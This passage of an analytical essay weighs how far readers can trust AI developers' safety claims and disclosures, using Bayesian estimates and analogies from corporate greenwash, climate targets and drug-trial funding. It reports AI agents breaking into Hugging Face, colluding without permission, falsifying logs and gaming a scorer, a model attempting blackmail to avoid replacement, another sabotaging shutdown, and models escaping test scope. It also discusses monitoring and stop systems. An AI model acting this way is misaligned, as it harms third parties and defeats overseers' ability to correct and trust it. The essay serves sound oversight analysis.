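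In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and assessed Anthropic's claim in two parts. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting known vulnerabilities (plausible range 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The evidence on finding new vulnerabilities was much less clear. Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations in May were 262% above their 2025 level, but companies were also spending far more on looking for them.

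Epoch AI's review partly answered Khlaaf's questions. Cloudflare and the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program, thought Mythos Preview produced few false positives. But the evidence comparing it with existing tools supported the sceptics. It found one minor vulnerability in curl, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased.

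Anthropic's warning was therefore right about exploiting vulnerabilities and perhaps exaggerated about finding them. Schneier's view that smaller models were just as capable holds for recognising some vulnerabilities, but not for exploiting them.

### Testing the warning about Astra

OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can, without human help, either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

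AISI's Zero Energy range comes closer to this than the earlier ranges. It has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI spent five months building it and expected it to remain unsolved for much longer than it did, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical.

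GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which shows with 95% confidence that it succeeds on this range at least 78% of the time. But a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and again there were no active defenders. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The model was also hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection (52% against 51%), an ability that matters much more when someone is watching the network.

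The ratings also matched how the models ranked in the test. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only "High", one level below Critical, and Sol failed every attempt. If OpenAI had been giving models frightening ratings for publicity, it could have rated Sol Critical too. But an advertiser would also want each new model to sound more impressive than the last, so the ratings alone could not show whether OpenAI was exaggerating. The test results do much to support the ratings.

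AISI switched off the safeguards for these tests, so its results confirm that the models are dangerous without safeguards. The results don't show how dangerous the product sold to customers is, or whether OpenAI was right to release it.

Developers have also warned of harms that mostly did not appear. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Withholding it was a precaution rather than a firm claim of danger. Two recent warnings largely held up, but two cases are too few to estimate how often developers are right.

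### When the victim speaks first

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether its own data had been affected. Forlini also reports that an internal monitor at OpenAI raised an alert on 19 July, staff found evidence against OpenAI's own models on 20 July, and OpenAI named them publicly on 21 July.

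In that statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was accurate, but the alert came three days after the victim had gone public. Readers learned only from OpenAI's August report that the company had been unaware of the breach for about a week.

The law may not have required OpenAI to disclose the breach. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines state laws in California, New York and Illinois that share a definition of a reportable incident. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as physical injury. The fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and Arnold and Llerena thought it unclear whether the breach qualified.

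But OpenAI had practical reasons to admit the break-in. Hugging Face was already reconstructing it and might have traced it to OpenAI. This pressure makes the admission weaker evidence of OpenAI's candour. It hardly affects how likely the admission is to be true, because a company would be very unlikely to confess falsely to breaking into another one.

Suppose that 95% of candid developers would admit such a breach. If nobody else knew about it, perhaps 20% of other developers would too, so an admission would be 4.75 times as likely from a candid developer. If a victim were investigating, 80% of the others might admit it, and the ratio would fall to 1.2. A reader who was 62% confident that the developer was candid, the figure from the earlier example of a developer's record, would become 89% confident in the first case and 66% in the second.

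Some of OpenAI's later disclosures came closer to the first case. On 28 July it reported that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. In its August report, it conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Anthropic searched its own records and disclosed in July that its models had carried out three break-ins. That disclosure also deserves more credit than an admission made under pressure, although it is easier to admit such a thing just after a rival has done so.

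The July statement also advertised OpenAI's models. It described the incident as involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged security teams to apply for access. A reader can believe the admission without accepting the claims about how capable the models are. The publicity did OpenAI little good, since states that sued the company in October accused it of creating "cyberhacking agents".

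### What METR added

OpenAI invited two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) changed the public account in three ways.

The first was that about 1,200 agents (separate running copies of the models) had communicated without permission, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. OpenAI's July statement had named the models but not given the number of agents, and the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that people had previously believed only one or two were involved.

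METR also corrected OpenAI's July statement that the models were looking for the answers to a test. METR found that the models had already worked out how to produce answers and were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, so that they could pass those answers off as legitimate.

METR reported that agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions. In roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, they succeeded in places, though only on a small scale. Greenblatt added that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the automated scorer (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

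All three findings make the incident look worse than OpenAI's first account did. That is a good reason not to treat a company's first admission as complete, even when everything in it is sincere. It doesn't show that OpenAI had hidden anything, because OpenAI had called its July findings preliminary and was still investigating.

METR's account has limits too. OpenAI decided which dates and questions the investigators would cover. Greenblatt lists the exclusions, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its own systems had been compromised, and the quality of its internal investigation. OpenAI had the most to lose on those subjects. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. One critic complained that OpenAI was taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms.

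OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted it. OpenAI helped more than it had to, extending the investigators' visit from two days to six and giving them more data after they pointed out gaps. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Forlini noted that OpenAI's own report still left out the exact instructions its researchers had given the agents.

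METR admitted in a footnote that it was aware during the work that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that such considerations had "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction. The admission is credible because it damages METR's reputation for independence. METR stood by its substantive conclusions, but readers should allow for the possibility that it worded some of them more gently than an investigator without that concern would have.

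## Does blanket distrust make developers disclose less?

METR's concern about discouraging future invitations also applies to ordinary readers. If readers dismiss every reassurance a developer gives and hold every admission against it, the developer may reasonably decide to publish less. Whether it does depends largely on how those readers treat developers that say nothing.

### Three audiences

Suppose a full safety report, detailed enough for someone to check, costs a developer $2 million to prepare. The table shows how the developer's profits change, in millions of dollars, with three kinds of audience. The figures are invented.

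| Audience | Report with no serious fault | Report that admits a fault | Silence | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every claim | −2 | −2 | 0 | Nobody |
| Punishes admissions and overlooks silence | +8 | −32 | 0 | Only developers with good news |
| Assumes the worst of silence and rewards checkable detail | +8 | −12 | −40 | Everyone |

The first audience is the blanket sceptics. They do the developer no harm, but nothing it publishes will change their minds, so it may as well save the $2 million. The developer tells the second audience only good news. With the third, admitting a fault costs the developer $10 million in sales, but silence costs it $40 million. This is the suspicious audience that drives unravelling, and it too can misjudge a developer that has a good reason for silence.

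Real audiences are mixed. A developer with a fault would do better to publish once the third audience made up about 7% of its market if everyone else were a blanket sceptic, but only at about 53% if everyone else punished admissions. Blanket scepticism therefore discourages disclosure much less than punishing admissions does.

Punishment can also discourage testing. A developer that faces the second audience and has promised to publish whatever it finds will skip a test if it thinks the test has more than a 20% chance of finding a fault. With the third audience, the developer would do better to run the test, because that audience would treat a missing test like any other silence.

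Some people who think of themselves as blanket sceptics belong to the second audience, because they give reassurances no weight but believe every admission. They are right to trust admissions more than reassurances. In the earlier example, an admission of danger had a likelihood ratio of 16 and a reassurance only 2.2. But they are wrong to draw no conclusion from a developer's silence.

### When activists punish selective good news

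Lyon and Maxwell (2011) showed mathematically in *Greenwash* how pressure for honesty can make some companies say less. They define greenwash as publishing good news about a company's environmental or social record while withholding the bad. They had noticed that activists attacked BP, which advertised its efforts on climate change, more than Exxon, which was openly sceptical about the problem.

In the model, a company has two projects, and each succeeds with probability r. The company's manager learns each outcome with probability θ and can withhold it but can't lie about it. If the company announces one success without disclosing the other outcome, an activist investigates and may expose and punish the company. The activist never punishes a company that announces nothing.

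The activist affects what the manager discloses when the manager knows of one success and one failure. Without punishment, the manager announces only the success. If the expected penalty is at least as large as the most the company could gain from greenwash, the manager never does this, and instead publishes both results if r is below 1/(2 − θ) and says nothing otherwise.

Suppose a company has two projects, each with an 80% chance of success, and its manager knows that one succeeded and the other failed. If the manager had a 50% chance of learning each outcome, the limit is 67%. The company's 80% success rate is above that, so it stays silent. Investors then value it as if it had about 1.3 successes, because the manager may not know the results, whereas full disclosure would reveal exactly one success. If the manager had a 90% chance of learning each outcome, the limit would be 91%, and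 the company would publish both results. Investors would then find silence suspicious and value a silent company at only about 0.6 of a success.

The threat of punishment therefore makes companies with good reputations and poor information, which Lyon and Maxwell call "uninformed greens", stay quiet, but it makes companies with bad reputations and good information more open. If the activist also penalised silence heavily enough, the uninformed greens would have no reason to stay quiet.

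The real-world evidence that Lyon and Maxwell cite mostly concerns companies becoming more open. Firms in polluting industries were more likely than others to respond to shareholder resolutions by disclosing their carbon emissions. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave to environmental matters in their annual reports. Work in Progress' *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (2016) also identified scrutiny from civil society as a key influence on whether companies disclose selectively. Lyon and Maxwell's evidence of companies falling silent was little more than interviews in which managers said they avoided promoting their good deeds for fear of seeming self-serving.

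If the model applies to AI, the developer most likely to disclose less when critics attack it is one that has a good reputation for safety but hasn't tested much. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that governments encourage companies to adopt systems for measuring their environmental impact, because a company known to have the facts can't claim ignorance. If safety tests were compulsory, AI developers couldn't claim ignorance either.

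### Companies that keep climate goals quiet

The best-known figures on companies falling silent come from South Pole, which develops carbon projects and advises companies on climate. In 2022 it surveyed more than 1,200 large companies with net-zero targets in 12 countries. Its report *Going green, then going dark* (2022) reported that one in four had set targets based on climate science but did not plan to publicise them. The Japan Times (2022) gave the figure as 23%.

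South Pole suggested that media scrutiny, criticism from campaigners and the threat of lawsuits "may be deterring" companies from being more open. A single survey can't show this, or even that silence had become more common. The companies reported their own targets, and some may have listed them on a public register without advertising them. Three-quarters of all the companies surveyed had increased their net-zero budgets, so a silent company wasn't necessarily doing less.

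South Pole's later survey covered more than 1,400 companies. In nine of 14 sectors, most companies said they were deliberately cutting back on climate communications, according to Green Lodging News. South Pole sells climate services and benefits when companies talk about their climate plans, so it has a reason to present silence as a problem.

NewClimate Institute, a climate research group, disputed the trend. It had examined the climate strategies of more than 70 large companies since 2022 and found no sign that they were retreating from well-supported claims. Several were dropping carbon neutrality claims they couldn't justify. Danone, for example, stopped calling individual brands such as Evian carbon neutral and adopted a more specific target of cutting methane emissions from fresh milk by 30% by 2030.

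NewClimate Institute advocates stricter rules for such claims, so its interpretation also suits its aims. Its method would miss goals that companies never announced, which are what South Pole asked about. Both could be right if criticism drives out bad claims and also discourages some good ones. Counting announcements would not separate these effects. For example, an AI developer that stopped saying "our model is safe" and began publishing the results of three named tests would tell readers more, even though it made fewer claims.

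### Doctors and drug company money

People in medicine have also argued over reflexive distrust. In 2012 Kesselheim and colleagues asked 269 internists (specialists in adult medicine) to judge summaries of made-up trials of three made-up drugs. The researchers randomly varied each trial's rigour and its stated funding, which came from industry, the National Institutes of Health (NIH, a US government agency) or no outside source (*Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians*, NEJM, 2012).

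The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, and were most willing to prescribe drugs tested in the most rigorous trials. But at any level of rigour, naming industry as the funder made them think less of the trial's methods, trust its results less and become less willing to prescribe the drug. They were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when industry had funded the trial as when the NIH had.

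The researchers saw this as a problem. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012) quotes their view that a trial's rigour, "not its funding disclosure", should mainly determine its credibility. Jeffrey Drazen, who edited the journal that published the study, agreed in an editorial headed "Believe the Data". Drazen knew that company trials could mislead. Seven years earlier, he had signed the journal's statement on heart attacks missing from the report of a Vioxx trial.

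The post on the journal's own site sided with the doctors, arguing that no summary can mention every decision that might favour a sponsor, such as not publishing a failed trial, switching the main outcome or testing a drug against a weak competitor. Worst Pills, Best Pills accused Drazen of defending the drug industry's interests. Jerome Kassirer, a former editor of the journal, told American Medical News (2012) that the industry had lost doctors' trust and that the answer was "much more transparency".

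The sceptics have the better argument about how far to trust the results, because Cochrane's review implies that readers can learn something from the funder's name that they can't learn from the methods section. It is harder to defend the doctors for marking down the methods, which were described identically. Someone who marks down the methods because of the funder, and then also trusts the result less because of the funder, is counting the same suspicion twice.

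The experiment can't show whether halving was too much, because the drugs didn't exist and so there was no right answer. The fair discount probably also changes over time. Turner and colleagues' figures imply that a favourable article about an antidepressant became stronger evidence after trial registration, so a discount that suited the older drugs could have been too large for the newer ones.

*Comparing the Clinical Trial Characteristics of Industry-Funded Trials and Non Industry-Funded Trials* (Hughes, Van Bakel et al., 2024) offers some support for Drazen. Among about 1,500 trials in three leading journals, industry-funded trials used placebos and blinding more often than the others. Their main result was also positive more often (82% against 54%). Hughes and colleagues concluded that doctors should judge a trial by its rigour rather than its funder, but acknowledged that they had looked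 only at published trials. They therefore can't answer the complaint that companies leave bad trials unpublished.

Doctors may also be less distrustful than Kesselheim's study suggested. Its participants knew it was about funding and may have reacted to the funding for that reason. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) describes a trial in which 354 French general practitioners read summaries of real studies without knowing the trial's purpose. Their confidence was 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale when the summary named the company that paid, and naming it was unlikely to lower confidence by more than about 0.6 points. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* describes a trial among Dutch psychiatrists in which naming an industry funder made no clear difference either. The psychiatrists were more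 critical of positive results, whoever had paid.

These experiments measured what readers thought and did not measure what companies published in response. Many doctors distrust industry-funded trials, yet Hughes and colleagues found that 78% of these trials had posted results on the US government's register, compared with 41% of other trials. Legal duties may explain much of that gap, but the finding at least shows that companies can keep disclosing to an audience that doubts them.

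### The blackmail test

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card that it said was its first to include a detailed alignment assessment. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails implying that a newer model would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. Its instructions told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values.

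Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. Given other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Many headlines left this out. In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, the journalist Sharon Goldman (2025) reported a backlash from people who said the results made them distrust both the model and Anthropic. She praised the company's openness, but thought other developers would probably disclose less to avoid a similar backlash.

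Her examples can't support that prediction, because they came before the backlash. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but published its report on the model only weeks later. In April, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not a frontier model. OpenAI had also just launched a public page of safety test results. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Anthropic, unlike some of its rivals, had published a full safety report at launch.

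In *Claude 4 You*, the blogger Mowshowitz replied to Anthropic's critics that the company had looked for such behaviour and reported it, while similar things happened everywhere. He quoted a researcher who had seen blackmail from all the leading developers' models, though the supporting data were not yet public. The commentator David Manheim imagined that only one car company published how many people its cars killed. That company would look monstrously unsafe but would also have the clearest incentive to reduce the number.

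A simple calculation supports this reply. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that 90% of advanced models would show the behaviour in such a test, and an 80% chance that only 5% would. The reader should initially give each model a 22% chance of failing. Once one model has failed, the chance for each of the others rises to 75%, even if their developers have published no results. A customer who leaves the developer whose model failed for a rival that has published nothing would avoid much less risk than the headlines suggest.

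Staying silent didn't fully protect the rivals either. Within days, the outside group Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow the shutdown.

The backlash doesn't seem to have stopped Anthropic from disclosing safety information. Later in 2025 it published a pilot risk report (Anthropic, 2025) that covered how it monitored its models and whether they might deliberately underperform. Its system cards grew from about 120 pages in May 2025 to more than 200 in September 2026. But length is a poor measure of candour, and Anthropic may be less easily deterred than others because it presents itself as the careful developer. If the backlash persuaded another company not to run such a test, the public would probably not know.

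### What staff say about publishing

The most direct evidence comes from people who have worked for developers. *On closed-door AI safety research* collected their accounts in 2025. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, met resistance on several projects when publishing research that drew attention to existential risk. A former policy researcher at the company said that publishing was much harder "if you're publishing a problem without also publishing a solution". A company that expected the public to punish admissions would behave this way.

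Leo Gao, another OpenAI researcher, disagreed. He said that the company published most of its research on existential risk and that he felt no pressure, though he added that he might be unusually good at ignoring it. At Google DeepMind, former researchers told the Financial Times that the company had become cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. It had imposed a six-month embargo on some research. Researchers at Anthropic said they were largely free to publish, though they sometimes decided that a paper wasn't worth the effort.

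These are a few people's recollections, mostly about research papers rather than system cards. According to the post that collects them, ordinary reasons, such as lack of time or fear of helping attackers, may explain most unpublished work. Fear of bad publicity probably keeps some findings private, but there is no example in these accounts of a developer omitting something because an earlier disclosure was criticized. The causal evidence is therefore too thin to support a claim that criticism never silences developers or that it usually does.

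### Credit and leniency after the hacking incidents

The hacking incidents of July 2026 were a harder test, because the models broke into real systems. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic "deserve credit" for disclosing the incidents, but that a system depending on voluntary transparency "is not a safety system". Freedman runs an organisation that promotes independent verification, and both support a bill to establish it. They somewhat overstate how much the public relied on the companies, since Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. But their point holds for the break-ins by Anthropic's models, which nobody noticed at the time.

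Anthropic found those break-ins after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to review its records, so one company's admission led to another's even though OpenAI was getting a lot of bad publicity. OpenAI also kept disclosing. It announced its September pause and, after at least seven states had sued it, published a further account of its safety measures in November. Both companies might have published more if they had faced less hostility, and victims, rivals and regulators were all giving them other reasons to disclose.

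One critic has argued that people should be less lenient, not more, toward developers that are partly transparent. The critic accepted that OpenAI and Anthropic were more open than Amazon, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, but thought people were treating well-written reports as proof of good conduct. The critic wanted developers to earn trust through sacrifices, such as giving up any right to approve what outside evaluators publish, rather than through essays and statements of concern.

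This argument is right that a developer's admission of one failure doesn't show that its other reassurances are true, so outsiders should keep checking them. But the argument can do harm if "less leniency" means attacking the more open companies because they have disclosed more to criticise. The critic conceded that pressure might reduce transparency, especially if it fell harder on the more open companies, and wanted public ratings to penalise developers that published no safety framework or hid incidents. The critic was also willing to soften if developers took the costly steps, whereas blanket sceptics would remain just as distrustful.

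### Ways of responding

The first remedy is to judge a silent developer at least as harshly as one that reports a fault, unless it has a good reason for its silence. A buyer comparing a model that did badly on a test with a model that has no result could give both the same bad score. That would remove most of the advantage of not testing. If the silent developer then published a better result with enough detail to check, the buyer could raise that developer's score.

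Readers can also keep blame for a fault separate from credit for reporting it, as with Anthropic's missing bioweapons filters. If they combined the two into a single impression of the company, the blame and credit might cancel out, and they would learn nothing about its safeguards or its candour. The credit should stay smaller than the blame, so that developers still have a strong reason to prevent faults. In the table at the start of this section, a developer facing the third audience is $20 million better off with a clean report than with one that admits a fault.

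Lyon and Maxwell's model suggests that critics who punish selective good news should also ask what quiet companies are hiding. It also supports requiring developers to run certain tests, so that none can pretend to have no results. Kesselheim and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion about medicine. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* quotes their call for openness about protocols and data, independent review of the outcomes that trials measure, and an end to selective reporting. An AI developer could similarly publish a list of planned tests before running them and then report every result. Readers would then have less need to guess from the developer's interests how far to discount its claims.

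Regulators can reduce the penalty for honesty more directly than readers can. They could waive fines for accidental breaches that developers report promptly, as the FAA does for pilots, but keep them for deliberate breaches and concealed incidents.

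## Working out the discount for three real claims

The same calculation works for very different claims. Anthropic has rated a risk as low, OpenAI says it can stop a model within 35 seconds, and Anthropic says criminals are unlikely to steal its models. The reader turns each claim into a statement that is either true or false, writes down a prior, and chooses ranges for the probability of candour (h), the miss rate (e) and the false-alarm rate (f). The earlier formula turns these into a likelihood ratio, and the reader multiplies the prior odds by it. The reader then allows for anything important that the claim leaves out.

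All the inputs below are illustrative guesses, and another reader could reasonably choose different ones. The last column of each table shows how much belief in the claim changes when one input varies across its range and the others stay at their middle values.

### Anthropic's "low" rating for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings as low. That word is imprecise. In June, Anthropic had to correct its system card for Mythos 5 because it had written "low" in the summary and "very low" in a later section. A reader needs a more precise claim, such as "Mythos 5.2 has no serious tendency to act against Anthropic's intentions that Anthropic has failed to notice". This is stricter than Anthropic's claim, because the risk could be low even if the model had such a tendency, as long as the company's monitoring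 contained it.

A prior of 80% to 95% seems reasonable, because earlier Claude models have misbehaved but caused no catastrophe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of a hacking test, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5.2 seems better behaved. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5. But that result comes from Anthropic's own tests, so it is part of the claim and shouldn't also raise the prior.

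For h, a range of 0.6 to 0.9 reflects a fairly good record and a strong motive. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed break-ins that nobody outside had noticed, and the company raised its risk rating in August. But it published the new rating while launching a product and preparing to sell shares.

The miss rate is probably high. Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's risk "very low" before AISI published its nine bad runs, although none of them was a catastrophe. Mythos 5.2 also often notices tests. In 43% of transcripts from its automated behaviour tests, Anthropic found signs in the model's internal activity that the model had recognised a test and let this influence a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complained that the system card contains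 almost nothing about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

| Input | Range | Middle value | Belief when only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 80–95% | 90% | 86–97% |
| h | 0.6–0.9 | 0.75 | 93–94% |
| e | 0.3–0.8 | 0.5 | 91–95% |
| f | 0–0.1 | 0.05 | 93–94% |

The middle values give a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raise the reader's belief from 90% to 93%. The final belief ranges from 81%, with every input at its least favourable value, to 98%, with every input at its most favourable. The prior affects the result most, followed by the miss rate.

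Anthropic's interest in the answer removes about a third of the claim's weight, but better tests would strengthen the claim more than greater honesty would. Even a perfectly candid company with the same tests would have a ratio of only 1.9, which would raise the reader's confidence to between 94% and 95%.

The most useful disclosure would be how often the model misbehaved in tests it recognised and in tests it didn't. If the two rates were similar, e could fall towards 0.3 and belief could rise to about 95%. If the model behaved much worse in tests it didn't recognise, the reader should raise e and lower the prior, because that would be direct evidence of a hidden tendency. The value of e is already high partly because this comparison is missing, so the reader shouldn't discount the claim again for it.

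### OpenAI's 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops model output "within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene". 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. A monitoring system or a person sends Control Room the job's identification number. The next time the job asks the model for output, the system checks whether the job still has permission to run, and refuses if it doesn't. There is a delay because the system stores permissions briefly before rechecking them. If Control Room itself fails, the system refuses all requests from the jobs it covers.

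The statement to judge is "Control Room reliably stops output from any research job using OpenAI's most advanced models within 35 seconds of an order". It is much more definite than "the risk is low". It doesn't cover ChatGPT or OpenAI's other public services, which have separate controls.

Refusing a request is not technically difficult, and OpenAI had already paused many research jobs after the attack on Hugging Face. But a shutdown in September took two and a half hours, so a prior of 50% to 85% allows for doubt about whether the new system works reliably.

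An h of 0.7 to 0.95 is higher than the h for Anthropic's rating, mainly because OpenAI's claim is a factual one that many engineers could contradict. OpenAI also admitted that the system isn't instantaneous and explained why. However, Fortune (2026) reported in July that some safety experts thought OpenAI's models might already have passed the danger level at which the company had promised to "halt further development". That casts doubt on OpenAI's promises more than on its description of a working system.

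OpenAI can test the system by stopping jobs and timing them, so e should be fairly low. It isn't zero, because a system that works in a test might fail when the computers are overloaded or when a model tries to evade it.

| Input | Range | Middle value | Belief when only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 50–85% | 70% | 75–94% |
| h | 0.7–0.95 | 0.85 | 84–90% |
| e | 0.1–0.4 | 0.2 | 82–90% |
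| f | 0–0.1 | 0.05 | 87–88% |

Here the middle values give a ratio of 3.0 and raise belief from 70% to 87%. The full range is 62% to 97.5%. The discount of about 30% is close to the one for Anthropic's rating, but this claim raises belief much more because OpenAI's test is better.

A reader could still draw too much comfort from the 35-second figure. It leaves out the time it takes to decide to stop the job. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring stops a job automatically if it detects that a model in training has reached the internet. For other alerts, staff may take up to 30 minutes, the limit set by OpenAI's August rule. Stopping a model's output also might not stop a program the model had already started. The reader can be 87% confident in the 35-second figure, but much less confident that OpenAI would contain an escape in time.

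OpenAI could narrow the range by letting an outside evaluator choose jobs at random, order them to stop and publish how long each took to stop. Sixty successes in a row would show with 95% confidence that the system works at least 95% of the time under those conditions. The reader could then rely on the measurements instead of a guessed prior.

### Anthropic's protection against thieves

Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, Stein-Perlman quoted Anthropic's claim to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", including attempts by "organized cybercrime groups". The claim dates from 2025, but weight security still matters to Anthropic's safety case, and the company listed it among its protective measures in the August 2026 risk report.

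The claim excludes insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights, so the exact claim is that an organised criminal group would fail to steal Anthropic's weights without help from those insiders. The same procedure doesn't work for OpenAI's corresponding claim that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk, because OpenAI didn't say which attackers it meant.

The prior of 40% to 80% is lower than those for the other claims because criminals often break into well-funded companies. The claim's age is another reason for caution, as AI models have become much better at hacking since it was made. Criminals may eventually have tools as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra.

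A range of 0.5 to 0.8 seems fair for h. Anthropic needed to meet this security standard, and according to Stein-Perlman, it added the exclusion for insiders shortly before the standard took effect. He presumed that the company couldn't have met the old version. But Anthropic published the exclusion, which let critics find it. The miss rate is hard to estimate because testers find only the weaknesses they think to look for, and a thief may leave no trace. The false-alarm rate is higher than before because a good team of testers will find some fault at almost any company.

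| Input | Range | Middle value | Belief when only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 40–80% | 60% | 48–85% |
| h | 0.5–0.8 | 0.65 | 66–70% |
| e | 0.3–0.7 | 0.5 | 64–72% |
| f | 0.05–0.2 | 0.1 | 66–68% |

The middle values give a ratio of 1.4, a discount of 45% and a final belief of 68%. The full range is 41% to 90%.

Most readers will want to know whether criminals could steal the weights by any route, including through an insider. Stein-Perlman pointed out that many attackers can hack an insider's account, so the exclusion may cover far more than disloyal staff. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a group unable to defeat the company's outer defences or its staff controls directly could still get in through an insider's account. Belief that the weights are safe then falls from 68% to 54%. It falls to 61% if that chance is 10% and to 41% if it is 40%, so the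 exclusion affects the result more than h, e or f does.

The best single disclosure would be the result of a simulated attack in which outside testers start from an ordinary employee's account and try to reach the model weights. Anthropic could publish whether they succeeded without describing their methods.

The discount also depends on who makes the claim. In 2025 xAI claimed that its security was sufficient to stop "a motivated non-state actor". Stein-Perlman found this very implausible, because xAI gave no justification and even Google didn't claim to be that secure. With an h of 0.4 and the same e and f as for Anthropic, xAI's claim would raise the reader's confidence from a prior of 20% to only 23%.

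### From belief to action

Suppose a reader has decided that there is a 95% chance that Mythos 5.2 has no serious hidden tendency to misbehave. Whether to take a precaution still depends on what it costs and what it would save. A precaution is worth taking when

probability of danger > cost of the precaution / loss it would prevent

For example, a company might let the model make payments. Having a person approve every large payment costs $10,000 a year. If the model has a harmful tendency, approval would prevent an average loss of $500,000. The cost is one-fiftieth of that loss, so approval is worthwhile if the probability that the model has the tendency is above 2%. At 5%, approval prevents an average loss of $25,000, two and a half times its cost. If the person caught only half of the bad payments, the threshold would rise to 4%, so approval would still be worthwhile at 5%.

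Another office might use Fable, the same model with stricter safeguards, to sort old newsletters on a computer with no access to anything else. Checking its work costs $1,000 and could prevent a $5,000 loss, so the check is worthwhile only if the probability of danger is above 20%. At 5%, it would save only $250 on average, so the office should skip it and rely on the claim.

Refusing to use the model is also a precaution, and it can be expensive. If the company making payments would give up $200,000 in benefits to avoid the same $500,000 loss, refusal makes sense only when the probability of danger is above 40%. A 5% chance of danger is high enough to justify human approval but far too low to justify refusal. A company that refused to use a model whenever a safety claim was unproven would lose most of the benefit for little extra safety.

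When the possible loss is enormous, the developer's word is rarely enough. If the loss is 5,000 times the cost of a precaution, the line is 0.02%. To move from 90% belief in safety to 99.98%, a reader would need a likelihood ratio of about 555, which requires an h of at least 99.8% even if the tests are perfect. A government facing such a loss should take the precaution or get evidence that doesn't depend on the developer. But this reasoning can justify almost any precaution if the imagined loss is large enough, so the government should also compare precautions and choose the ones that prevent the most harm for the money.

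### Is this false precision?

The 93% is a rough estimate because its inputs are guesses. A reader who gets 93% for one model and 91% for another has no good reason to prefer the first. The probabilities of loss and the costs may be guesses too.

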